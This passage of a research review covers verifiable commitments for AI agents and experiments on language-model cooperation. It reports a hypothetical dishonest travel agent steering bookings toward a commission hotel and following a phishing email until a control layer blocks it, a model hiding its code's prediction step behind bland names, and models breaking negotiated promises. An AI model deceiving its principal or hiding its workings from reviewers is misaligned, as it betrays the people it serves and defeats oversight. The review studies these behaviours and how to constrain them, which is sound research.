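An unsupported claim of safety raised disclosure by almost half, and a passed attestation added very little on average, though its effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.237 with the bare claim to 0.640 with a passed attestation, while GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's each fell by about 71%. A failed attestation lowered disclosure in all ten models. The researchers conclude that current models can reliably detect danger signals but can't reliably verify safety.

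The attestations were simulated, and the experiment assumes that a model discloses more when it considers its surroundings safer. Principals could also avoid the problem by checking the attestation with ordinary software and releasing the secret to their agent only if the attestation passes, though the agent would still have to use the secret well. In an earlier trial, Bottazzi and Park had language models negotiate under these confidentiality rules in the board game Diplomacy, and the models formed fewer and weaker alliances than they did in ordinary negotiation.

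### Proving what a model did

Cryptography can let Bob check a computation without trusting the hardware that ran it. Alice runs a model and produces a short mathematical proof that these weights, given this input, led to this output. Bob can check the proof far faster than he could repeat the computation. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, Alice can also keep the weights or part of the input secret.

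Bob then has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof. The proof shows only that the model produced the output, so Alice can still ignore the output and overfish. She can also run the model several times and show him only the result she likes, unless they fix the input and any randomness beforehand.

The main obstacle is that proving a large model produced an answer takes much more computation than producing the answer, and the computation needed grows with the size of the model. Someone who rents a closed model over the internet can't produce the proof, because only the provider has the weights.

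#### Proving that a request follows a rule

Proving that a request follows a rule is much easier than proving how a model arrived at it. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, describe a proof of the first kind and built a working version of part of it. The proof is tied to the agent, the exact request, the circumstances and the version of the rule, though the working version doesn't yet include the circumstances. The tie to the agent stops another agent from reusing the proof, and the tie to the request stops a proof about a modest catch from authorising a large one. A one-time number and a time stamp guard against using the same proof twice.

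The paper distinguishes between evidence of who an agent is, evidence that its request is allowed, and evidence of what it then did. Alice's agent could prove that a request to land 100 fish follows the rule, but the boat could then land 300. The paper calls this gap between the authorised request and the executed action a central open problem. The lock avoids this problem only if it carries out exactly the request it checked.

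#### Signed records

A signed record helps others verify afterwards what an agent did. An ordinary log isn't enough, because whoever runs the agent can edit the log, swap the model or write the agent's messages themselves. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

Their proposal starts with a document that specifies the agent's configuration and the kind of proof required for each part. For a model accessed over the internet, they favour *Web Proofs*. A notary helps to certify the transcript of an encrypted exchange with the model's provider, so the person running the agent can later show what the provider sent while keeping passwords and private prompts hidden. In tests, Web Proofs typically took less than three times as long as ordinary requests. The overhead depends on the length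 of the exchange, not the size of the model, which makes Web Proofs far more practical than proving the model's whole computation.

Bob has to trust both the notary and the provider, which could secretly run a different model. Alice can't forge an entry, but she can delay or withhold one. Grigor and colleagues' guarantee covers only the authenticity of the results she delivers. A record therefore suits a promise such as "I will show you a certified answer before noon", where a missing record counts as a breach.

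### What identity cards and payment mandates leave out

Many agents already publish an *agent card*, which describes who they are and what they can do. Cards help Bob find Alice's representative and know whom to complain to, but they don't certify how it will behave. Grigor and colleagues note that the leading schemes assume an honest host and don't connect an agent's declared configuration to what it actually does. Alice could publish an accurate card and then replace the model behind it. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the infrastructure that still needs work.

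A blockchain standard called ERC-8004 has one registry for agents' identities, another for feedback from others, and a third for checks on the agents' work. These records help to build a reputation, but they describe past conduct and don't stop an agent from cheating later.

Payment systems for agents are also spreading. With x402, a website can quote a price that an agent pays automatically in a digital currency. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates that limit how much an agent may spend for its user. But a mandate mainly protects Alice from her agent. A commitment to Bob would also have to restrict Alice, for example by preventing her from withdrawing the mandate before he is paid.

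Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, a survey since updated with data to September 2026, counted 530,266 identities registered under ERC-8004 and 432,913 x402 payments on one blockchain. They found that the standards were widely adopted but economic activity was limited, so it is clearly easier to register an agent than to give others a reason to rely on it.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

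Ciliberto and colleagues combine several of these methods in a system that comes close to the lock on Alice's winch. The parties write their agreement in a precise formal language. The agent works inside a program called the *Airlock*, which controls its access to the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action can't break the agreement, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

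DupocBot also relies on proofs, but it has to prove how the other program will behave, which is infeasible when that program is a neural network. Here the proof covers only a single action, not the reasons for it, so nobody has to look inside the model.

#### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and get a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which works for the agency, and the agency wants to be sure it will be paid its fee.

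| Part of the contract | Terms |
|---|---|
| Clauses that must always hold | Commit at most €2,000, including fees; send the passport only to the consulate; book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
| What the Airlock holds | The passport, and a €300 fee separate from the travel budget |
| Goal | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Settlement | The agency gets the €300 once its agent proves that it has met the goal |
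| Refund | The family gets the €300 back if the consulate refuses the visa or the 30 days run out |

The hotel ratings come from an *expert*, in this case a model and a prompt that both sides fix when they sign. Its verdict is final, and asking again about the same hotel with the same evidence returns the recorded answer. Both parties use remote attestation to check that the real Airlock software is running before they hand anything over.

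#### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock works out for itself what the agent must prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier claim:

```
for every situation that fits what the agent can see and respects the clauses,
and for every situation that the action could lead to from there:
    the clauses still hold
```

The proof must also show that the tool's description covers this action. Otherwise an action with no described effects would pass, because there would be nothing to check.

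For a hotel booking, the proof is mostly arithmetic. If the agent has already committed €900, a booking with a maximum charge of q is allowed only if 900 + q ≤ 2,000 and the hotel has a high enough rating. When the proof is harder, the agent can use proof software or another AI system to find it. Neither has to be trustworthy, because the Airlock checks the proof.

Finding a proof takes time, and the situation may change meanwhile. The agent therefore states how many of the Airlock's regular checks may occur before the action runs, and its proof must cover any changes that could happen in that time. If the proof arrives too late, the request lapses.

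#### A session with a dishonest agent

The paper follows an agent that would rather serve the agency than the family:

1. It tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating.
2. It requests a rating and gets 5. It asks again and gets the same answer.
3. It finds the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books one night for €900.
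4. It reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, asking for the passport at an unknown address. It tries to comply, but the Airlock blocks the message because the address isn't the consulate's.
5. With all three nights booked, it asks for the fee. The Airlock rejects the request because the consulate hasn't granted the visa yet.
6. It sends the passport to the consulate, which grants the visa. The agent never sees the contents of the passport, so it can't leak them some other way.
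7. It asks for the fee again, this time with a proof that it has met the goal. The Airlock pays the agency €300 without asking the family.

The Airlock blocks these actions because no correct proof exists for them, not because it detects the agent's motives or recognises the email as a trick. The family is also bound, since it can't refuse to pay for completed work. Both sides can therefore make credible promises, although only the agency's agent acts.

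The clauses don't make the agent spend wisely. After paying €900 for one night, it has €1,100 left for two more. If every suitable hotel costs €600 a night, it can't book both. The family would get back its €300 but might still have to pay for a night at the Aurora. A limit per night would prevent this, but someone has to think of it before signing.

#### What the paper proves and what it assumes

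Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under seven assumptions, the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent tries. Settlement can begin only when the goal holds, and if the contract has a deadline, either settlement or termination begins by then. They also provide a version of the proofs that a computer can check.

| Assumption | What it requires in the travel contract |
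|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker accepts only correct proofs |
| Complete descriptions | The description of each tool covers everything that could happen while it runs, such as a fee or a cancellation |
| Safe start and supervision | The contract starts only when the clauses hold, and the Airlock keeps to them between the agent's actions |
| Correct execution | The Airlock carries out exactly the action that it checked |
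| Accurate records | The payment company never charges more than the recorded limit, and hotels honour their confirmations |
| Adequate terms | The clauses and goal capture what the family and the agency want |
| Isolation | The agent can't reach the passport, the money or the outside world except through the Airlock |

None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest, which is the main strength of the approach. Several concern the world outside the Airlock, where proof gives way to other kinds of evidence. For spending, the Airlock first records the maximum charge and only then asks the payment company to authorise it. For each payment,

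actual charge ≤ authorised limit ≤ recorded maximum.

The recorded maximums add up to at most €2,000, so the actual charges will too, as long as the payment company enforces its limits. Similarly, a genuine confirmation shows that the booking service sent it, but doesn't guarantee that the hotel will keep the room.

The terms can also be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so an agent could satisfy every clause and still arrange a useless trip. A hotel could write its description to win a high rating from the expert. The researchers suggest using AI systems to search for such loopholes before anyone signs, and reusing contract templates that people have already reviewed.

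They don't measure whether agents can find the proofs in time and at a reasonable cost, leaving that to later work. The guarantee alone doesn't show that the system is useful, because an Airlock that rejected every action would also comply with the clauses.

#### From one agent to two

The paper covers one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave the case of several agents sharing resources to a second paper, so they haven't yet solved Alice and Bob's problem on the lake.

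Their approach suggests a solution. Each boat could have an Airlock that blocks a large catch unless a shared record shows that the other boat has already taken one. Neither boat could go first, so both would keep to the modest catch. Alice and Bob would each be waiting for the other to overfish, but this would be harmless because they cooperate while they wait. Both would have to trust the record, and each would need to attest the other's Airlock before giving up the chance to overfish.

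This works because it is a promise *not* to do something. An Airlock can reliably block an action, but it can't guarantee that an agent will complete a task or that a bank will process a payment. For promises to act, the parties still need something like escrow, so that the other side gets compensation if the promised action doesn't happen.

### Matching the mechanism to the promise

| Mechanism | Kind of commitment it can support | Main way it fails |
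|---|---|---|
| Legal contract | A promise whose breach a court can establish and money can repair | Missing evidence, or a defendant who can't pay or be reached |
| Escrow | Payment on a condition that a third party can judge | A mistaken or corrupt third party |
| Smart contract | Automatic payment or forfeiture, based on facts that the blockchain can record | Faulty code or false reports from outside |
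| Protected hardware with attestation | Running a particular program, using an exact copy, or deleting a secret if there is no deal | Physical attacks, flaws in the processor, or loss of power |
| Cryptographic proof of a model's output | Using the answer of a particular model | High cost, or a principal who ignores the answer |
| Proof that a request follows a rule | Making only permitted requests | An action that differs from the request |
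| Signed execution record | Showing afterwards what an agent received and did | Records that the host withholds |
| Agent identity card | None by itself; it helps others find whom to hold responsible | A different model behind the same card |
| Payment mandate | Keeping an agent within its user's spending limit | A user who withdraws the mandate |
| Proof-Carrying Contract | Avoiding forbidden actions, and paying when the agent proves that it has met a goal | Badly chosen terms, inaccurate records, or a way around the Airlock |

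## Do today's AI agents cooperate more when they can bind themselves?

Researchers have tested this with language models in simple games whose software carries out every commitment exactly. The experiments test whether AI agents can find good commitments, agree on them and act sensibly once bound. They don't address how to verify commitments, because the software guarantees them.

Recent models rarely cooperate in a one-off game when told to maximise their own score, so commitments could raise cooperation a lot. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play one-off versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games, with no way to commit. Five of the six defected almost every time. The sixth, GPT-4o, was the oldest and cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

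### Programs that read each other

To write a good program for an opponent that can read it, a model has to understand what other programs will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) with 239 existing programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model read a program and predicted whether it would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string.

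Copies of another model, Kimi-K2, then wrote programs to play against each other. Each run had ten stages. At every stage both agents wrote a program, and the programs played either ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a match of the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a small grid collecting coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Cooperating therefore means leaving the other player's coins alone. The programs could read each other's code as they played, and each agent saw the other's previous program before writing a new one.

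The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to mislead their opponent where it helped. All three kinds did best against cooperative agents. The other two kinds exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents.

One deceptive agent worked out that its opponent in the Coin Game always chose its next step by a fixed rule. It planned a program that would predict this step and pick the best reply. To hide the prediction, it planned to reuse the opponent's functions so the code looked familiar, give the important parts bland names, and add a decoy function that appeared to make the decision. The finished program kept the bland names but left out the decoy, so a careful reader could still have found the prediction step.

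Reading each other's code may have contributed little to cooperation in these games. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on variants of tit for tat, which require only the history of play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't run the same games with the code hidden, so their results don't show whether transparency helped.

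In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, a looser version of CliqueBot that needs no agreed text. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation. But the instructions suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat, so the model didn't have to discover cooperation for itself.

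The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful kinds of Kimi-K2 agent spread. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mix. These simulations compare the average payoffs of three sets of instructions, so they don't show that any particular program is an equilibrium.

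Lin and colleagues had o4-mini revise its program repeatedly in response to the other agent's code, using scores and error messages as feedback. Two such agents quickly found the best outcome in three small coordination games, but their performance was unstable when they had to gather food together on a grid. The experiment doesn't test commitment, because the agents shared the rewards in every task and so could not gain by defecting, and because the finished programs did not read each other's code.

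### Contracts negotiated before the game

Contracts offer a more direct test. In 2023, Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied them among reinforcement learners, AI systems that learn by trial and error. According to *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), agents in this line of work could bargain only over a number in a fixed contract. Language models can negotiate the terms themselves.

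Wyse and colleagues built a board game called CT-Bench to see what terms they would choose. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. Entering a square costs one chip of its colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each has two green chips for the neutral corner squares. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. There are 80 boards of three types:

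- On 20 *independent* boards, each player can finish alone.
- On 20 *mutually dependent* boards, neither can finish alone, and each needs two chips from the other.
- On 40 *asymmetric* boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip.

Each of six models played against a copy of itself. The models were told to be selfish and to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit. They also received the best route for each player, so that the game would test bargaining more than path-finding.

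In the baseline without contracts, players could promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, then refuse when the time came. On some boards, one player controls the last squares before the goal and no longer needs the other once its own route is secure. That player is then tempted to refuse, just as Alice is tempted to defect after Bob has cooperated.

With a contract, the players first had up to eight turns to negotiate. Wyse and colleagues tried three types.

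| Contract | What the players negotiate | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chip contract | Who pays for which squares | Code transfers the chip when the player moves |
| Plain-language contract | Who pays for which squares | A judge model reads the negotiation and decides whether it covers each move |
| Points contract | How many points, up to 20, each gives the other on finishing | Code transfers the points at the end |

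For the two contracts enforced by code, another model turned the negotiation into a structured list of terms, which both players had to accept. A player who ran out of the chips promised in a chip contract scored 0. Under every contract, players could still make non-binding promises, as in the baseline.

The table gives averages over the six models. Joint reward is the two players' total score as a share of the highest possible total, and the figures for broken promises cover only non-binding promises.

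| | Joint reward, all boards | Promises broken, all boards | Both beat acting alone, asymmetric boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 32% | 0% |
| Chip contract | 89% | 29% | 6% |
| Plain-language contract | 75% | 33% | 9% |
| Points contract | 78% | 30% | 10% |

Only the chip contract clearly raised joint reward. Because it already covered some of the chips the agents needed, they made 38% fewer promises outside the contract. They broke those promises about as often as before, so the contract did not make them noticeably more honest.

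On independent boards, the players cannot both beat what they would get alone. On mutually dependent boards, a player acting alone gets nothing, so both gain whenever both finish. Both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a chip contract and 46% with a plain-language contract. On asymmetric boards, the chip contract raised Blue's average score by 68% and left Red's about the same. The average result was therefore close to a Pareto improvement, but Red had little reason to sign.

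#### Which models gained

| Model | Promises broken without a contract | Joint reward without a contract | Joint reward with a chip contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 91% | 93% |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 72% | 88% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 66% | 90% |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 84% | 83% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 52% | 82% |

GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models account for the whole average gain. Haiku 4.5 and Llama Maverick mostly kept their promises and already earned over 90% of the maximum, so a contract could raise their earnings only slightly. Llama Scout is an exception, because it broke half its promises but still did fairly well without a contract.

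#### Where the contracts failed

The plain-language contracts failed even though they covered as much as the chip contracts, about 2.6 squares per game on mutually dependent boards. The players needed four chips from each other, so they still had to trade for the rest. With a plain-language contract, they proposed 1.4 further deals per game, compared with 3.0 under a chip contract, and accepted half as many. They cited the contract as a reason in 94% of refusals, compared with 74% for chip contracts. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on an agreement that wasn't sufficient.

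The judge doesn't seem to be the cause. It wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves, though this figure doesn't include moves it wrongly refused.

The points contract had a different weakness. It was meant to give Red a reason to help Blue on asymmetric boards, since Blue could give Red some of the points it won. But in 39% of these games, only one player was promised any points. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red opened by demanding 20 points, and they settled on 18 for Red and nothing for Blue. Red also did better when the players could see each other's position and chips. GPT-4.1 playing Red then secured 12.9 more points than it promised to give, compared with 5.1 when this information was hidden. Transparency about how much each side needs a deal can therefore help the stronger side, even if both sides benefit from seeing each other's commitments.

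Models also misjudged their own interests. In another negotiation, on a mutually dependent board, GPT-4.1 as Blue repeatedly and wrongly insisted that it could finish alone, and it nearly turned down a contract it needed.

A contract can reduce the parties' combined score when they already cooperate well. On mutually dependent boards, GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 together earned about 130 points without a contract and 120 with a chip contract.

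### Contracts, mediators and reputation

CT-Bench compares contracts only with one another and with plain promises. Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation, and had models play both each other and copies of themselves. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They played four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, a game in which one player must trust another to share a return, and a game in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other's price.

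The researchers added one of four mechanisms to each game:

- *Repetition*: the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- *Reputation*: partners change every round, but players can see how their new partner behaved before.
- *Mediation*: players may delegate to a mediator, which chooses actions according to a published rule that depends on who else delegates.
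- *Contracts*: players may sign an agreement to pay each other depending on what they do.

For example, Alice and Bob could sign a contract that anyone who overfishes the lake pays 2 to the other. If Bob cooperates, Alice would then get 1 from overfishing instead of 3, which is less than the 2 she would get from cooperating. If Bob overfishes, she would get 1 from cooperating and 0 from overfishing. Alice would do better by cooperating either way, and so would Bob.

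For both mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and the winning design took effect. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four mechanisms if further rounds are likely enough and players can see enough of the past. The theory therefore doesn't predict which mechanism agents will use best.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which users switch to whichever models earn more.

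| Mechanism | Average over all pairings | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, the partner's own record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators, which both let agents bind themselves before acting, were best at producing cooperation. Competition among models strengthened cooperation under these mechanisms, but eliminated the little cooperation that existed without any mechanism. Repetition also worked well without binding anyone, so parties that keep meeting can cooperate without commitment.

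Reputation did badly because the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good record brought no reward. It did slightly worse when the models had more information about a partner's past. Verification afterwards relies on others responding sensibly to a record, which these models often failed to do.

Results also differed between models, which the averages don't show. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Scores above 1 are possible because contracts move payoffs between players. The researchers note that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A representative that behaves this way may raise the total payoff but leave its own principal with a smaller share.

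### Binding, bargaining or good nature?

Agents might cooperate under a contract because it binds them, because negotiating helped them find a good plan, or because their training made them agreeable. Distinguishing these causes matters because a principal can't rely on an agreeable model if the other side can choose a ruthless one.

Training clearly affects how much agents cooperate. In CT-Bench, six models with the same selfish instructions broke between 1% and 94% of their promises. The two Llama models accepted more trades that didn't benefit them than the other models did, so their high joint rewards partly reflect generosity. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) finds a similar spread among twelve models in the Prisoner's Dilemma. None fell within the 20% to 50% range of human cooperation rates in such experiments, and the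 paper describes each model as either far more cooperative or entirely uncooperative.

Instructions can matter as much as training. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource. When told to maximise profit from the current round, the agents bid as the Nash equilibrium predicts. When told that the game was repeated and that everyone would gain by bidding less, two agents came close to the best joint outcome without any contract. But these instructions also told them to match low bids and punish high ones, so the agents may simply have been following that advice.

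Cooperation that depends on the agents' inclinations is easily broken. In *Social Priors* (2026), groups of five agents shared a fishery. Four ordinary agents could sustain it, but when one agent trained to be antisocial was added, no group kept the stock alive for twelve months. In one run, the antisocial agent caught 30 tons while the others caught 10 each. When they objected, it agreed to catch 10 next time.

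The effect of negotiation is harder to isolate. In CT-Bench, players had as many turns to talk under the points contract as under the chip contract, but nothing enforced their promises of chips. Joint reward rose by only one percentage point, which suggests that talking alone does little. But the players discussed points rather than routes, so they may have missed the planning benefits of negotiating over squares. A better test, which neither CT-Bench nor CoopEval includes, would let players negotiate a chip contract that nobody enforces.

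The evidence that binding itself helps is stronger. Wyse and colleagues also ran a version of their game in which players swapped chips on the spot, so neither had to trust the other to pay later. The chip contract raised joint reward only from 81% to 84% in that version, but from 77% to 89% when players relied on promises. We would expect this difference if the contract helps mainly by making promises binding.

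The effect is clearest when different models play each other. On mutually dependent boards, GPT-4.1 played Qwen-3-30B, which seldom keeps its promises. When Qwen moved first without a contract, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. When Qwen moved second, it kept none of its 31 promises and rejected trades that would have helped both models.

| | GPT-4.1's average score | Qwen-3-30B's average score |
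|---|---|---|
| Qwen first, no contract | 3.2 | 51.5 |
| Qwen first, chip contract | 48.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen second, no contract | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen second, chip contract | 54.0 | 47.2 |

The chip contract made both sides better off in either order. Even the model that had been exploiting the other gained, because it no longer lost deals by breaking its promises.

### How far the results reach

Most CT-Bench games pitted a model against a copy of itself, which probably makes agreement easier than between different models. Every model except GPT-4.1 played each board once with each contract. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, and the share of games in which both players finished under the plain-language contract varied by about 10 percentage points between runs. Small differences between contracts for a single model could therefore be due to chance.

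The games are also small and fully specified. A chip contract can list every square that matters, but most real agreements have to deal with events nobody foresaw. Wyse and colleagues expect code-based contracts to do worse in those conditions, where plain language might regain some of its advantage. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handled the Prisoner's Dilemma better than the other games partly because they may have seen it many times in training.

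All the models in the program-writing and contract experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may make fewer mistakes like those GPT-4.1 made about its own route, which would help them reach good contracts. They may also be better at finding gaps in a contract after signing it, but these contracts were too simple to test that.

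## Do people gain when AI representatives act for them?

The experiments in the last section measured what AI agents earned when they weren't representing anyone. People who appoint an AI representative care about what they themselves gain, and they have to decide what to tell it. People often become more cooperative when they instruct a machine in advance, but this doesn't always leave them better off.

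### Deciding in advance

In 2019, Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch studied people who instruct a machine in advance instead of acting for themselves. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) review this line of research in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* and report that people bargain more fairly and cooperate more in public goods games when a program they have instructed acts for them.

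A harder test is the *collective-risk dilemma*, which researchers use as a simple model of problems like climate change. Each member of a group starts with some money and can pay part of it into a common account over several rounds. If the account reaches a target, everyone keeps the money they have left. If the account falls short, they will probably lose that money, so each player wants the target to be met but would like the others to pay for it.

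*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) found that groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when artificial agents played for them. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants wrongly expected agents to contribute less than people would.

One explanation is that a plan fixed in advance binds the person who made it. Suppose Alice plays for herself and sees in the third round that Bob has paid nothing. She may feel cheated and stop paying too, even though the group could still reach the target. If she had programmed an agent beforehand, it would keep following the plan she made when she was calm. This works even if nobody else can verify the plan, because it protects Alice from her own later reactions.

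### When the plan misses the target

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, tested whether people would keep to such plans if they could revise them. They recruited 460 people online in 115 groups of four. Each player started with 40 coins, worth £4, and each group had ten rounds to collect 80 coins. If a group fell short, its members had a 50% chance of losing whatever they had left.

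A player who pays a fair share of the target, 20 coins, is certain to keep the other 20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays anything, each player has an even chance of keeping all 40, which is also worth 20 on average. A group might therefore reasonably decide to gamble. In the 2022 experiment, the risk of losing everything was 90%, so paying nothing was worth only 4 coins on average and gambling made little sense.

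In 44 of the groups, people chose their own contributions each round. In the other 71, each person filled in a table that told an agent what to do:

- how much to pay in the first round;
- how much to pay after that, depending on the others' average payment in the previous round;
- a total for the common account at which to switch to a second set of responses.

Nobody could change an agent during the game. Afterwards, the researchers ran a surprise second game with the same groups, and people who had delegated could reprogram their agents before it began.

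Delegating groups did worse in the first game, where 42 of 71 (59%) met the target, compared with 37 of the 44 groups (84%) that played for themselves. The gap depended on how finely players could adjust their payments. When they could pay 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 coins, about half of the delegating groups succeeded, compared with 91% of the groups that played for themselves. When they could pay only 0, 2 or 4, the success rates didn't differ significantly.

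When they had only three payments to choose from, delegating groups contributed significantly more than the other groups in both games. They averaged about 92 coins in the first game and 79.85 in the second, against a target of 80. But their totals varied widely around these averages. A group that finishes with 78 coins runs the same risk as one that finishes with 0, and its members have already spent about half their money. People playing for themselves could see a shortfall coming and pay a little more in the last rounds, while the agents could only follow their tables.

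Delegation also made contributions less equal within groups, because some agents gave more to make up for others who gave less. Han and colleagues report similar inequality in the earlier research on this game and suggest it may explain why most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves.

More encouragingly, Terrucha and colleagues found that people who had delegated and failed raised their contributions in the second game, as if correcting a mistake rather than punishing a betrayal. Groups that had played for themselves and failed tended to contribute much less in that game than groups that had succeeded. This comparison is weak because only seven of the groups that played for themselves failed the first time. The delegating groups also had extra information, because they saw between the games how everyone had programmed their agents. They might learn that a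 player whose agent had contributed little had programmed it to match the others, which is easier to forgive than deliberate free-riding.

These results are consistent with the 2022 experiment, which had larger groups and a higher risk. They suggest that a fixed plan helps people most when they might lose their tempers, and least when success depends on small adjustments. A ready-made agent might avoid some programming errors. Han and colleagues describe an evolutionary model in which choosing such an agent is the most beneficial option in the long run.

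### How far is this from a verified commitment?

The agents in the collective-risk game share some features with the representatives that Alice and Bob need on the lake. They bound their principals for the length of a game, and nearly all were conditional. Only 16 of the 284 people who delegated programmed their agent to pay the same amount whatever the others did.

Players couldn't read one another's programs before writing their own, so a player's program, like a secret contract, gave the others no reason to change theirs. The programs also responded to other players' payments, as in ordinary reciprocity, rather than to their commitments.

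The second game came closer, because players had seen the programs from the first game. Terrucha and colleagues compare that first game to a binding pledge that honestly signals each person's intentions. But everyone could reprogram before the second game, so players had seen only each other's past intentions, which might have changed.

A direct test would let people inspect one another's programs, lock them in, and then play. Comparing this with a version that hides the same programs would separate the effect of people being bound from the effect of others knowing they are bound. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison, so we can't tell from them whether people gain from verified conditional commitments as the theory predicts.

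Verification requires the other side to know that it is dealing with a machine, which could make people less cooperative, an effect the theory leaves out. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which bots were better than people at getting human partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with bots. Han and colleagues also cite studies in which people cooperated less with artificial agents than with other people, and were keen to exploit agents that they expected to cooperate. A representative that punishes defection would be harder to exploit, but only if the people facing it believed that it would punish them.

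### An adviser, a coach or a delegate?

People might gain from an AI representative simply because it negotiates better than they do. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 243 people, who traded coloured chips in 81 groups of three. Each player privately knew how much each colour was worth to them. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two decided whether to accept.

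Every group played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from the same language model:

- an *adviser* recommended a move, which the player could change;
- a *coach* commented on a move that the player had drafted;
- a *delegate* made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

Players chose on every turn whether to use the AI help, and the other players couldn't see their choice. The researchers measured each group's total gain from trade as a share of the highest possible gain. In an earlier experiment, 72 groups without AI averaged 0.537.

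| | Would choose it for another game | Change in group gain compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 |
| No help | 21% | |

People preferred the adviser to the delegate, even though the adviser barely raised their gains and the delegate seems to have raised them by about a sixth. The paper's abstract calls the delegate's effect significant, but it is significant only before correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.033 before and 0.10 after). The estimated gain for individuals was smaller and less certain. Access to AI also wasn't randomly assigned, because the groups without it came from the earlier experiment, though recruitment and pay were the same.

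Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a "human filter". People with an adviser rewrote 29% of the offers they had requested, more often making them smaller than larger. About 70% of those with a coach left their offers unchanged after hearing its comments.

The trades don't fit this explanation very well. Players completed 158 trades with an adviser's help, worth an average of 3.20 to the two sides combined, and 160 with a delegate's help, worth 3.29. The games differed much more in the trades that people proposed without help, which were more numerous and more valuable in the delegate games. By these figures, unaided trades account for nearly nine-tenths of the difference in total value. The delegates' offers may have improved the rest of the bargaining, or the result may partly reflect chance.

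In the delegate games, AI negotiators did not exploit people who went without them, which is one fear about such systems. Players who never used the delegate for an offer gained slightly more than those who did (0.218 compared with 0.201), and both groups gained more than the average of 0.179 for players without AI. Zhu and colleagues caution that the players who chose to play unaided may have been good bargainers.

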